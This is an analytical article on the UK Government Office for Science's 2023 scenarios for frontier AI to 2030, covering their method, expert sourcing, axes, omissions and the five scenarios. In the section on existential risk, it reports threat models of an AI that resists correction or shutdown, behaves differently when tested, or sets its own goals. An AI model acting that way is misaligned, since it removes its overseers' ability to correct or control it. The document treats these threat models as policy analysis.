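# The UK Government Office for Science scenarios for frontier AI to 2030

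## What the scenarios are and how they came to be published

The AI 2030 scenarios are five accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop by the end of the decade. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote them in 2023 so that officials could test AI policies against several possible futures before adopting them.

GO-Science advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and is led by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Professor Dame Angela McLean. According to its *About us* page, its duties include long-term thinking, which it calls "Futures and Foresight", and convening SAGE, the group of scientists that advises ministers in an emergency. The office is operationally independent but is administratively part of a ministry, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department takes on part of the work of the Department for Science,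 Innovation and Technology, whose abolition the government announced in July 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

In GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the full version of the 2023 set, the five futures run roughly as follows:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI: highly capable open-source models, which anyone can obtain and adapt, cause serious harm through accidents and misuse.
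- AI Disrupts the Workforce: businesses automate work with capable but narrow systems that tech firms control, and the public turns against it.
- AI "Wild West": a great many moderately capable systems are in circulation, some of them run by authoritarian states, and the authorities struggle with the volume.
- Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: very general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to test in every use.
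- AI Disappoints: progress is slower than many expected and investors start looking elsewhere.

### What "frontier AI" meant in October 2023

All five scenarios concern frontier AI, which the government defined as highly capable, general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that equal or beat the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 these were mostly very large transformer neural networks, which developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbot Bard as examples. It did not cover powerful systems that specialise in one task, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

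The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so the models that count as frontier change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but a new model of the same strength would not be one today. In the scenarios, "frontier" means the most capable and general models that exist in 2030. GO-Science left open whether they would share an architecture with the language models of 2023.

GO-Science first outlined the scenarios in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which described models that made regular errors and could not check their own work. They did well on some complex mathematics but failed at very simple problems. AutoGPT, an early attempt to let a language model pursue a goal by itself, frequently got stuck in a loop. GO-Science extrapolated from this technology, which was modest by later standards, when it imagined autonomous agents at large in 2030.

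### Why scenarios and not forecasts

A scenario, as GO-Science uses the term, is a story about one way things could go. Unlike a forecast, it has no probability attached and is not a best guess about what will happen. Each scenario had to be plausible, by which GO-Science meant only that the experts it spoke to generally felt it could happen. The five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and GO-Science expected the real future to contain elements of all of them.

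A UK government paper from the same month, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, did make forecasts. It uses a "probability yardstick" on which "unlikely" means 25–35% and "almost certain" means 95–100%, and it rates generative AI as unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Once 2025 had passed, readers could compare that rough probability with what had happened. They can't assess AI Disappoints this way because the scenario has no stated probability.

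GO-Science explained why it gave that up in the UK government paper on future risks. It argued that quantitative forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise. They may also miss things that are hard to quantify, such as what people will achieve by combining several AI systems, or how far the public will accept AI.

Experts disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of it. The experts GO-Science consulted expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people at most mental tasks, anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. GO-Science noted that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial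 interest in the technology, while independent researchers generally could not see inside the models. It chose to write about particular capabilities and their uses because a model can be dangerous or useful without being an AGI.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the replacement set, later made the case more generally by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation won't settle the matter. That is a fair argument for a seven-year horizon in a field moving this fast, but an official with the money to prepare for only two of five futures gets no help in choosing between them.

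GO-Science judged it almost certain that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided their makers kept their access to data, computing power, funding and skills. It treated that and a few other trends as background to all five scenarios, and used the stories to explore only the questions it considered open.

Two further choices make the scenarios gloomier than a forecast might have been. GO-Science wrote them "policy-off", meaning that the UK government takes no new action on AI before 2030, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. It called it implausible that the government would do nothing for seven years. It also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it spoke to thought that a good outcome would need government action. All five scenarios are therefore troubled by design, which is not evidence that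 trouble is likely.

GO-Science intended the scenarios mainly for government departments and the outside experts who work on AI policy, but thought businesses and local authorities might also find them useful for their own planning. The scenarios include events abroad, but GO-Science mostly explored the consequences for the UK.

### The three summit papers

GO-Science gathered its evidence between April and September 2023, through desk research and conversations with experts. The deadline was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the first global summit on AI safety. The week before the summit, the government released three papers for it, none of which was a statement of government policy. The government's website, GOV.UK, dates the papers 25 October, but the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), gives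 the date as "today (Thursday 26 October)".

The main one, the discussion paper on capabilities and risks, explains how developers build frontier models. It attributes the models' rapid improvement to more data, better algorithms and a 55-million-fold increase in the computing power used for training over a decade. It predicts that rapid progress will continue for several years. The paper sorts the dangers into societal harms (a polluted information environment, disruption to jobs, bias), malicious misuse, and loss of control. It argues that an AI system could take control away from people only if it had both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. Experts disagreed significantly about how likely that was. The paper does not try to settle the question, and concludes that the risks need more research however likely they are. A panel that included Yoshua Bengio,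 a winner of the Turing Award in computing, commented on the draft.

The second paper, which includes the probability yardstick, draws partly on intelligence assessments and covers only the period to 2025. It predicts that generative AI will amplify existing threats more than it will create new ones. It ranks digital threats such as fraud, impersonation and cyber-attacks highest for both likelihood and impact, and it excludes military uses.

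GO-Science wrote the third, *Future risks of frontier AI*. It covers what frontier AI could do in 2023, what it might do next, five large uncertainties about the technology and the context in which it develops, and then the scenarios. Each scenario has a summary, a few paragraphs on how the uncertainties turn out in that scenario, and a short list of questions for policymakers.

The same paper discussed existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. GO-Science held that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future systems that are misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misused or poorly controlled. That is a low bar, since almost any hypothetical danger from a technology that does not yet exist would meet it. The paper also recorded that many experts thought the risk very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it.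 Others objected that no one could independently test claims about hypothetical machines, and that the subject drew attention away from harms already happening.

GO-Science's account of what would have to go wrong is more useful to a policymaker. A model would need some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and would have to use it while defeating people's attempts to stop it. GO-Science sketched three ways this could happen. In the first, a self-improving system pursues a goal in a way that harms people and avoids correction or shutdown. In the second, one company pulls so far ahead that its model underpins many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. In the third, people gradually hand over more critical decisions until they depend on systems they do not understand and cannot go back.

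Experts disagreed partly about whether dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown or behaving differently when tested, could emerge unplanned or would appear only if somebody designed them. This matters for regulation because a government can ban a deliberate design much more easily than it can prevent an accident. Experts also disagreed about whether anyone could build a reliable off-switch. GO-Science's October outline names existential risk in only one scenario, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, where it remains a concern at the end.

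### From the outline to the full report

GO-Science promised twice in the October paper that a fuller Foresight report would follow "shortly". Its cover is dated January 2024, but the update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) page shows that the government added the report as "Annex C" on 28 April 2025, about fifteen months after the cover date and eighteen after the summit papers.

Nobody in government appears to have explained the gap publicly. The log entry gives no reason, and McLean's foreword to the 2026 set gives the year of writing and the month of publication without comment. A general election and a change of government came between the two, in July 2024, but nothing on the public record connects them with the delay. There is no sign that the full text was released publicly any earlier, so outside readers had only the October outline for a year and a half. Officials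 may have had copies, as McLean wrote that departments across government had used the scenarios, without saying when they started.

In a single annex of the 2026 set, GO-Science calls the earlier document both the "April 2025 report" and the "Jan. 2024 report". It was published in April 2025 and has January 2024 on its cover, but the thinking in it dates from 2023.

The delay also aggravated a weakness that GO-Science had already acknowledged. It had warned that it developed the scenarios quickly for the summit and might have missed evidence or perspectives, that parts of them might soon date, and that they might not suit every question about AI policy as written. In October it had thanked its contributors for working to "unreasonable deadlines" and conceded that many of its references were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. It had also said that the work leaned towards the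 technical side and would benefit from more behavioural and social science. Despite the haste, GO-Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, universities and policymaking across the two publications. But speed was its excuse for the gaps, and that is a weaker excuse for a document that was then not published for fifteen months. When the full report came out in April 2025, it still described AI as of October 2023, with GPT-4 among the newest models and a timeline that ended that year.

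GO-Science published the replacement scenarios on 15 June 2026, less than fourteen months after the full version of the original set became public. The new scenarios also end in 2030, so they cover about four years instead of seven.

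## How expert evidence was reduced to five uncertainties

GO-Science built the 2023 scenarios in four stages, and the first two determined what the scenarios could cover. It first looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are very hard to predict. It then drew an axis for each one, a scale between two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. After that, it combined the axes and wrote the stories.

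Most of this is standard practice. GO-Science followed the UK government's *Futures Toolkit*, a handbook that covers scenarios alongside tools such as driver mapping, in which a group sorts through the forces changing its subject. The Dutch public health institute RIVM describes much the same routine, which ranks those forces by importance and uncertainty. The UK government's *Scenarios*, a worksheet for facilitators, allows groups 45 to 60 minutes to turn their top uncertainties into axes. GO-Science did not say how long its own experts had for this step.

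### The experts

GO-Science consulted more than 70 people, over 50 of whom contributed to the October 2023 paper. Over 30 people from industry and academia helped with its scenarios, along with officials from many departments.

The UK government paper names 50 people. Seven of them worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and OpenAI and Anthropic had one each. In the full report, GO-Science names 29 outside experts, six of them from Google DeepMind. Most of the others were British academics, including computer scientists, roboticists, hospital doctors, a law professor and a philosopher of technology. Only one, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, held a post in economics. Twenty public bodies also took part, including the Treasury, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Food Standards Agency.

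Oddly, neither list includes anyone from Meta, although GO-Science singled it out as a company with the resources to compete at the frontier while releasing its models openly. Both lists also omit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs unemployment benefits, even though one of the five scenarios is about people losing their jobs.

About a fifth of the named outside experts who contributed to the full report worked for one AI company, which had a commercial interest in several of the questions. Nothing suggests that the company steered the answers, but outsiders can't check because GO-Science published very little about how it gathered and combined opinions. It mentions "various workshops" and rounds of peer review without giving the number of workshops, the questions or the attendance. Its list of experts mixes people who came to a workshop with people who only gave advice.

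It is also unclear whether the experts gave their views separately or in open discussion, where a senior figure can sway the others. The toolkit includes a method for avoiding this, Delphi, in which experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. GO-Science did not say whether it used Delphi or anything similar. It reported opinion in phrases such as "most experts we spoke to", and gave the view of "most experts" as its reason for leaving out any benign future, but "most" of 50 people could be 26 or 49. GO-Science was more careful about the experts' dates for AGI, noting that it did not claim a representative sample.

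### What GO-Science took as given

All the scenarios shared four background trends. First, GO-Science expected frontier models to keep improving. It based this on scaling laws, the pattern in which larger models with more data and computing power tend to perform better, and on industry experts' expectation that training the next generation would use about ten times as much computing power. Second, it expected a few companies to stay at or near the frontier, because academics and open source developers could not raise as much money. Third, it expected existing harms such as disinformation to get worse as AI tools became better and easier to obtain. Fourth, it expected businesses to keep building machine learning into ordinary services like banking, maps and online shopping.

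The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. Machine learning had already spread through online services, so GO-Science was only assuming that this would continue. The assumption about the leading companies is weaker. GO-Science accepted that open source developers might make a notable advance, but wrote that the big companies "would quickly be able to catch up" and cited no evidence for this.

Capability and ownership appear both here and among the critical uncertainties. This makes sense for capability, because one can be sure that models will improve but unsure by how much. Ownership seems to appear twice because of timing. GO-Science expected a few companies to dominate "over the next few years" and saw more room for change after that, but it never said when those years would end, which anyone writing about 2030 needs to know.

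### The five uncertainties and their axes

Desk research and workshops produced a list of smaller questions, or sub-uncertainties, which GO-Science grouped under five headings. GO-Science says there are 27, but the table in the web version of the report has 28 entries, and the original PDF has 29 because it puts "access" and "closed vs open source models" on separate lines. One of the entries under capability is just "capability". GO-Science did not explain how it grouped the sub-uncertainties, and some choices are debatable. For instance, it put misuse of AI under use, although many readers would look for it under safety.

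These are the two ends of each axis, in slightly shortened form:

| Critical uncertainty | One end in 2030 | The other end in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Lower: gradual improvement in generative AI and other specific tasks; systems only respond to requests, under human oversight; no self-improvement | Higher: an initial AGI that acts without human input, including in the physical world; it improves itself, can set its own goals and connects to other new technology |
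| Ownership, access and constraints | Controlled: mainly big tech companies own the models and run them centrally, and customers connect over the internet; high investment and computing needs per model; constrained supply of data, chips and algorithms | Open: more small start-ups and open source; more models run locally; low investment and computing needs per model; unconstrained supply of data, chips and algorithms |
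| Safety | More safe: reliable safety systems keep pace with AI; people can interpret the models, which follow widely accepted values; critical systems use AI only where there is confidence in its safety | Less safe: safety work lags behind AI; companies deploy systems before full testing; models are harder to interpret, reflect a limited set of values and can be biased or harmful; some critical systems use AI because usefulness trumps safety |
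| Level and distribution of use | Higher: AI is part of many daily activities; businesses make attractive AI products and disclose the AI in them; government and business seek the public's views; sentiment is positive | Lower: AI is less a part of daily life; there are few attractive products and the AI in them is opaque; government and business ignore the public's views; sentiment is negative |
| Geopolitical context | Higher cooperation: countries share resources and align their rules; less conflict and supply chain disruption | Lower cooperation: countries withhold resources and their rules diverge; more conflict and supply chain disruption |

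The sub-uncertainties under capability include how general AI will become, whether it will act on its own or improve itself, and how well it will cope with the physical world. The evidence in 2023 was mixed. According to the UK government paper, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 11% on the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college admissions test, but in the bottom 20% on a harder school competition. Some experts thought more data and computing power would be enough for existing designs to reach something like AGI. Others expected scaling to run into limits unless researchers found new designs and better hardware, and a number held views in between.

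The uncertainty called "Ownership, access and constraints" covers market structure, investment levels, open and closed models, and the supply of data and chips. GO-Science cited an unverified memo, leaked in May 2023, whose writer, supposedly a Google DeepMind engineer, warned that open source models were quickly catching up with those of Google and OpenAI. On balance, GO-Science's own experts thought open source models would not catch up, because the big laboratories had so much more money, data and computing power.

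The safety uncertainty covers whether people can control a model, understand its inner workings, align it with society's values and predict how it will behave in a new setting. It also covers how far people let AI run critical systems such as power plants. GO-Science pointed out that models developed to help with recruitment had given sexist responses, and that users could often get round guardrails, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests.

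The uncertainty called "level and distribution of use" covers topics from professional skills and public sentiment to misuse by criminals and hostile states. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, 5% of adults said they used AI a lot, 45% a little and 50% not at all. GO-Science suspected that some of those who answered "not at all" were using it without realising. In a later survey, only 17% said they could often or always tell when they were using AI.

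The geopolitical questions concern cooperation on AI, cooperation on other problems (especially climate change), the level of conflict in the world and the supply of chips. GO-Science included climate change because agreement on one issue has sometimes led to agreement on others, as it did after the Second World War. It noted that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. To show the danger of such concentration, it cited the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which affected a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production and 75% of its hydrogen peroxide supply, and closed several chip factories for months.

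### What the axes cannot express

Each axis combines several scales into one. The access axis has at least five parts: who owns the models, where they run, how much money goes into each, how much computing power each needs, and how freely data, chips and algorithms are available. If each part had two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, but the axis represents only two.

That leaves out an expensive model that a rich company trains on scarce chips and then gives away. Such a model was plausible in 2023, when Meta had just released Llama 2, which GO-Science discusses in its evidence on open source. It also leaves out a cheap model that a start-up keeps private. The distinction matters for policy because a government worried about open models can put conditions on a handful of large companies before they release anything, but it can't do the same with thousands of small developers.

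The use axis also combines several factors. At its higher end, AI is everywhere, companies are open about it, the authorities consult the public, and people are happy. GO-Science therefore could not use the axis to describe AI that is everywhere but resented or unnoticed, although its own survey evidence suggested that unnoticed use was already common. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, businesses deploy AI widely and the public turns against it. GO-Science scored that scenario 3 out of 5 for use, a score that could equally describe moderate use by people with no strong feelings about AI.

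Jobs and misuse appear at neither end of the use axis, though GO-Science listed misuse as a sub-uncertainty under use and asked about jobs in its description of use. The job losses in the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce therefore have no axis of their own. GO-Science partly addressed this in the 2026 set. After peer review, it made labour displacement a separate uncertainty to avoid "conflating" how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs.

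The same scenario scores 5 for safety. Its systems do what their operators expect, but companies rush them into decision-making without effective checks for bias, and biased decisions fall towards the less safe end of the axis. A single safety score can't show that a system is both reliable and unfair.

According to the UK government paper itself, future models might far surpass humans in some tasks while lagging in others. A single scale from lower to higher capability can't represent such a model, or a highly capable one that acts only on request. The geopolitical axis is based on the assumption that countries which cooperate over AI also have less conflict and steadier trade. But when the United States and China both endorsed a declaration on managing AI risks at Bletchley, the United States had already announced limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

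GO-Science's glossary says that axes should be "independent of each other", but open access and global cooperation overlap because the supply of chips helps to define both. A future with fully open access and very little cooperation would therefore need chips to be both plentiful and scarce. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario has the highest score for open access and the lowest for cooperation, and chips are scarce in its story.

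GO-Science had to simplify drastically, because even two outcomes for each of the 27 sub-uncertainties would give more than 134 million possible futures. It admitted that the axes were an "unrealistically binary simplification" and said that it restored the complexity when it wrote the stories. It did so for the futures it chose, as the chip shortage shows, but any future that the axes could not describe had already been excluded.

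Combining several factors into one axis would do little harm if those factors rose and fell together. For the access axis, GO-Science did give a reason to expect this. If better models keep requiring more data and computing power, open source developers will probably be unable to afford them. That is reasonable for volunteers and small firms, but not for a developer as rich as Meta.

### The wildcards

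GO-Science also wrote ten "wildcards", two for each uncertainty. These are radical outcomes it considered possible but not likely by 2030, and it suggested officials use them as shocks to test their plans against. In the wildcard called Superintelligence, an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every mental task. In another, a security breach at the leading AI company makes its models available to anyone with the skill and equipment to run them.

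A stranger possibility is that researchers align AI with human values and the AI then exposes contradictions in those values. GO-Science's example is a system that learns about animal welfare from how people treat their pets and is then used on a farm. It points out the inconsistency between how people treat pets and farm animals and struggles to make decisions, and its designers cannot settle the moral argument.

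Not all ten wildcards are so extreme. In Global Dissonance, countries impose export controls and try to build their own chip industries, and GO-Science's evidence showed that the United States was already spending over $50 billion on its chip industry. The wildcard goes further than what was happening in 2023, adding a surge in malicious use and a general disregard for safety, but it starts from events of that year.

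The line between plausible and unlikely outcomes is harder to draw for superintelligence. The higher end of the capability axis already includes an AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals, which GO-Science classed as extreme but plausible for 2030. GO-Science acknowledged that experts disputed whether superintelligence was possible, particularly by 2030, but did not explain how far self-improvement could go before the outcome became unlikely. None of the five scenarios requires officials to plan for superintelligence.

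## How 32 combinations became five scenarios

Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. In one of these, AI is highly capable, tightly controlled, safe and widely used, and countries cooperate over it. Officials could hardly test a policy against 32 futures, so GO-Science cut the number in two steps. It first compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted on those, and five became the scenarios.

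### Checking the combinations

GO-Science called its approach a hybrid. It used the workshop method from the Futures Toolkit, in which a group discusses how the future might turn out. A group can easily manage two axes, which produce only four futures. Five axes are harder to think about all at once, so GO-Science added General Morphological Analysis, a more technical way of working out which combinations of many factors could exist.

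The Government Office for Science took the method from Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society, who appears as "Ridley" in the report's reference list. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) explains that the analyst first splits a problem into variables and lists the possible values of each. Picking one value for every variable gives a "configuration", and the number of configurations grows very quickly as variables are added. A model of organisational design for the Swedish National Defence Research Agency had seven variables and 186,624 configurations.

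There are too many configurations to read through, so the analyst compares the values two at a time and asks whether each pair could exist together. If a pair could not, the analyst removes every configuration that contains it. Ritchey calls this a cross-consistency assessment and says that it typically removes 90% or even 99% of the configurations. The analyst judges only whether the two values are compatible, not whether one causes the other, so each pair needs checking only once.

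Ritchey gives three reasons for ruling out a pair of values: they contradict each other logically, experience suggests they are very unlikely to occur together, or the analyst rejects the pair on normative grounds. He warns analysts to use normative reasons with care and label them clearly. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, writes that the exercise also tests whether the concepts are clear. That test would have raised a problem with GO-Science's use axis, because "lower use" covers both how much people use AI and how they feel about it.

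GO-Science's five axes make ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four pairs of outcomes, so there are 40 pairs of outcomes to check. Ruling out one removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can still vary in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. If the experts had decided that open access and high global cooperation could not exist together, that would have removed all eight combinations with both, whatever their capability, safety and use. If they had then ruled out open access with high use, that would have removed only four more, because the other four had high cooperation and were already gone.

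GO-Science removed 19 of the 32 combinations, or 59%. This is far below Ritchey's typical figure, but his models have many more values to compare. If GO-Science only ruled out pairs of values, it must have ruled out at least four pairs, because no set of three or fewer leaves exactly 13 combinations. It may also have removed some combinations individually. It says it used "impact mapping" as well, which its glossary defines as a method for deciding "which features to build into a product", but it does not explain how it applied this method to the future of AI.

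The glossary's rule that axes should be independent can't be meant strictly, because the consistency check would then have had nothing to remove.

### The vote

GO-Science says the vote helped it find five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". In the 2026 set, it describes the same five as the ones experts judged most diverse and informative. GO-Science doesn't mention likelihood in either account. That is reasonable for a set of test conditions, since officials would learn very little from five versions of the future that everybody already expects. But diversity depends on the whole set, and a vote on individual candidates can easily produce five winners that resemble one another. GO-Science says only that the vote helped, so it may have adjusted the result to avoid this.

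GO-Science did not publish the consistency matrix, the list of 13 or the votes. None of them is in the full report, the October outline or the 2026 account of the method. GO-Science also did not say who voted or how many votes each person had. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a future left out of the five scenarios failed the consistency check or lost the vote, which matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for it.

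Like GO-Science, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations combined morphological analysis with expert consultation in *Advanced AI* and arrived at five scenarios.

### The scores

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis. For access, 1 means a few companies control the models and 5 means the models are open. On the other axes, a higher score means more capability, safety, use or cooperation.

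| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Openness of access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Level of use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The Government Office for Science did not explain how it arrived at these scores. They are useful for comparing the scenarios but too rough for arithmetic, because nothing suggests that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Readers also can't tell exactly which five of the 32 combinations the Office chose, because a score of 3 could stand for either of two outcomes. AI "Wild West" scores 3 for both capability and use, so it could have come from any of four combinations.

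### The pairings that experts found most coherent

GO-Science published some of the experts' reasoning. For each end of each axis, it listed the outcomes on other axes that experts considered "most strongly coherent" with that end. These lists contain 14 different pairings. The last column of the table below shows which scenarios have both outcomes in a pairing, counting scores of 1 and 2 as the lower end of an axis and 4 and 5 as the higher end.

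| Pairing | Experts' reason, in short | Scenarios with both |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capability, controlled access | Big firms have the data and computing power that progress needs | AI Disrupts the Workforce; Knife Edge |
| Higher capability, less safe | Safety work and regulation lag behind capability | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Higher capability, lower cooperation | Countries may enter an arms race | Unpredictable Advanced AI; AI Disrupts the Workforce; Knife Edge |
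| Lower capability, open access | Open source developers catch up when the big laboratories slow down | None |
| Lower capability, less safe | Misuse can still grow, especially with many different systems | None |
| Controlled access, higher use | Big firms are better at getting people to adopt technology | Knife Edge |
| Controlled access, higher cooperation | Countries can agree more easily if access is already controlled | None |
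| Open access, less safe | Authorities find open systems harder to monitor | Unpredictable Advanced AI; AI "Wild West" |
| Open access, lower use | Misuse may turn the public against AI | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| More safe, higher use | People use systems that they trust | Knife Edge |
| More safe, higher cooperation | Safety depends on processes that countries agree globally | None |
| Less safe, lower use | People avoid systems that they do not trust | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
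| Less safe, lower cooperation | Both problems exist today and may be related | Unpredictable Advanced AI; AI "Wild West" |
| Higher use, higher cooperation | Cooperation limits misuse and builds trust | None |

Experts linked high capability with controlled access and low capability with open access. Two of the scenarios don't follow this pattern. Unpredictable Advanced AI scores 5 for both capability and openness, and AI Disappoints scores 1 for both.

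The apparent contradiction arises because GO-Science was asking two different questions. The published lists show which outcomes fitted together best, while the shortlisting removed combinations that were too implausible to keep. A pair can fit together less well than another and still be far from impossible. If GO-Science had used only the experts' favoured pairings, it would have had no scenarios, because each of the 32 combinations contains ten pairs of outcomes and none has more than six favoured ones.

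The experts' reasons also depend on conditions that might not hold. They expected big companies to control the most capable models because such models would need enormous amounts of data and computing power. The UK government paper already noted in October 2023 that cheaper ways of getting similar performance could change this, and such a breakthrough happens in the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario. In AI Disappoints, a financial crash drives start-ups out of business and leaves the market to the big firms.

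GO-Science also had reason to keep such combinations. It wanted the scenarios to be "stretching", meaning that they should depart from what policymakers regarded as business as usual, and policymakers often already expect the most natural pairings. Ritchey likewise advises analysts to stay open to combinations that at first seem implausible or "just plain weird".

Unpredictable Advanced AI otherwise fits the experts' expectations well, with six of the favoured pairings, the most any combination could contain. AI Disappoints, the least dramatic of the five scenarios, has none, so on this rough count it fits those expectations worst. I would not put much weight on that, though, because GO-Science called its lists "a few key examples" and they are not entirely consistent. For instance, the list for lower use includes less safe systems, but the list for less safe systems does not include lower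 use.

The judgements have also changed over time. In 2023, experts associated open access with lower use of AI, because misuse might put people off. In the 2026 scenarios, however, GO-Science judged that capable open models would probably lead more people to use AI.

### What the five scenarios leave out

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, and four of the five score 1 or 2. Half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation, but no scenario clearly represents them. The UK government paper introduces the scenarios by contrasting a world of high cooperation and a few tightly controlled, highly capable models with a fractured world of many weaker, open ones. The AI "Wild West" scenario is close to the fractured world, but none of the scenarios resembles the cooperative one.

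GO-Science apparently thought close cooperation unlikely. Its example shocks for testing plans include global harmony over safety standards, which it lists among the things "we don't expect to happen". Yet it had defined both ends of every axis as plausible, including high cooperation.

The gap weakens one of GO-Science's findings. It recommended stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking whichever future arrived, because all five scenarios would go better with more of it. That is probably true, but a set of scenarios with no highly cooperative world can't show what might go wrong in one. Governments might agree on weak rules, for example, or take so long to agree that the rules no longer fit the technology.

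Access and safety are also correlated in the five scenarios. Both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. An official who wants to test a restriction on open models will therefore find those models only in scenarios with poor safety, and no scenario combines control by a few big companies with a low safety score. Even Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, which GO-Science considered the scenario with the most potential for catastrophe, scores 4. The experts did link open access with poor safety, but the published lists contain no link between controlled access and good safety. Officials who go by the scores could easily conclude that control makes AI safe, when the pattern comes from GO-Science's choice of scenarios.

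### Why there is no favourable future

The largest omission is a future that mostly goes well. GO-Science says it left out largely favourable futures on purpose. Inconsistency was probably not the reason, since the combination of high capability, controlled access, good safety, wide use and close cooperation contains six of the experts' favoured pairings, the same number as Unpredictable Advanced AI.

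The paper bases its argument on the policy-off rule and on the view of most of its experts that a good outcome would need government action. A scenario in which everything turned out well without any policy would have contradicted that view and given officials little to work on.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because experts can believe that only policy would make a good outcome secure and still accept that one might come about by luck. GO-Science says that a more positive future is not implausible. The policy-off rule also applies only to the UK, so other governments or the companies could have secured a good outcome, and GO-Science warns readers not to overstate the influence of any single government. GO-Science was more willing to include acatastrophic possibility. It kept the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife Edge because some experts thought it worth planning for, although others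 thought a catastrophic outcome to it implausible by 2030.

Excluding the favourable combinations looks like what Ritchey calls a normative constraint, the kind that analysts should label clearly. GO-Science labelled it several times but never said when it applied the constraint. It may have removed those combinations before the experts voted, or the experts may have seen them on the list of 13 and not chosen them.

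A set of five troubled futures may also make readers too pessimistic. When GO-Science showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, they found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and GO-Science thought the design of the scenarios had probably contributed. But the participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

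Officials can't use the five scenarios to see what harm an unnecessary rule would do. A strict licensing scheme might look sensible in four of them because each contains a serious danger it could prevent. In a future where AI was safe and useful, which the five don't include, the same scheme might needlessly delay new medicines. AI Disappoints partly makes up for this omission, since it has relatively little misuse and most people keep their jobs, but a bad rule would also have little benefit to destroy there.

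GO-Science's main defence for leaving out an ideal future is that the scenarios are meant for testing plans, and a future in which everything goes well is a weak test. It also points out that people disagree about what a favourable future would be. They differ on whether innovation and competition justify the risks of open models, and on whether progress should speed up or leave regulators time to catch up. A science advice office that described an ideal future would have had to take sides on questions that ministers should decide.

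GO-Science instead included a short "vision of a positive AI future", in which AI raises productivity, takes over administrative work in healthcare and speeds up drug design. Policymakers could use it as a starting point for their own preferred future. But it is mostly a list of benefits, with no scores and no account of how the world gets there, so they could not test a policy against it as they could against the five scenarios.

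The defence works well for stress-testing, which deliberately uses difficult conditions. It works less well for people who read the set as a general picture of 2030. It also does not show that a favourable scenario had to break the policy-off rule. In 2026, GO-Science kept that rule and still added Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom and mostly secure AI, to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities".

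## What happens in each of the five 2023 scenarios

Each scenario is a short history of the second half of the 2020s. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) gives each one two to four "turning points in 2025", invented events that push the world in a particular direction. It then describes 2030, including the benefits and the problems that policymakers would face. The October 2023 outline had no turning points, so outside readers did not see them until a third of 2025 had passed.

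GO-Science also judged how widely different groups would use frontier AI in each scenario in 2030. It based these levels on the scenarios themselves, without any quantitative study, and warned that each one is an average that hides a lot of variation. The levels summarise who benefits in each scenario, but they aren't separate evidence that the scenario is right.

| Use of frontier AI in 2030 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
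|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-skilled people | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Lower-skilled people | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-high | Low |
| Large companies | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Start-ups | High | High | High | Medium-low | Medium |
| Other small and medium-sized firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Public sector | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
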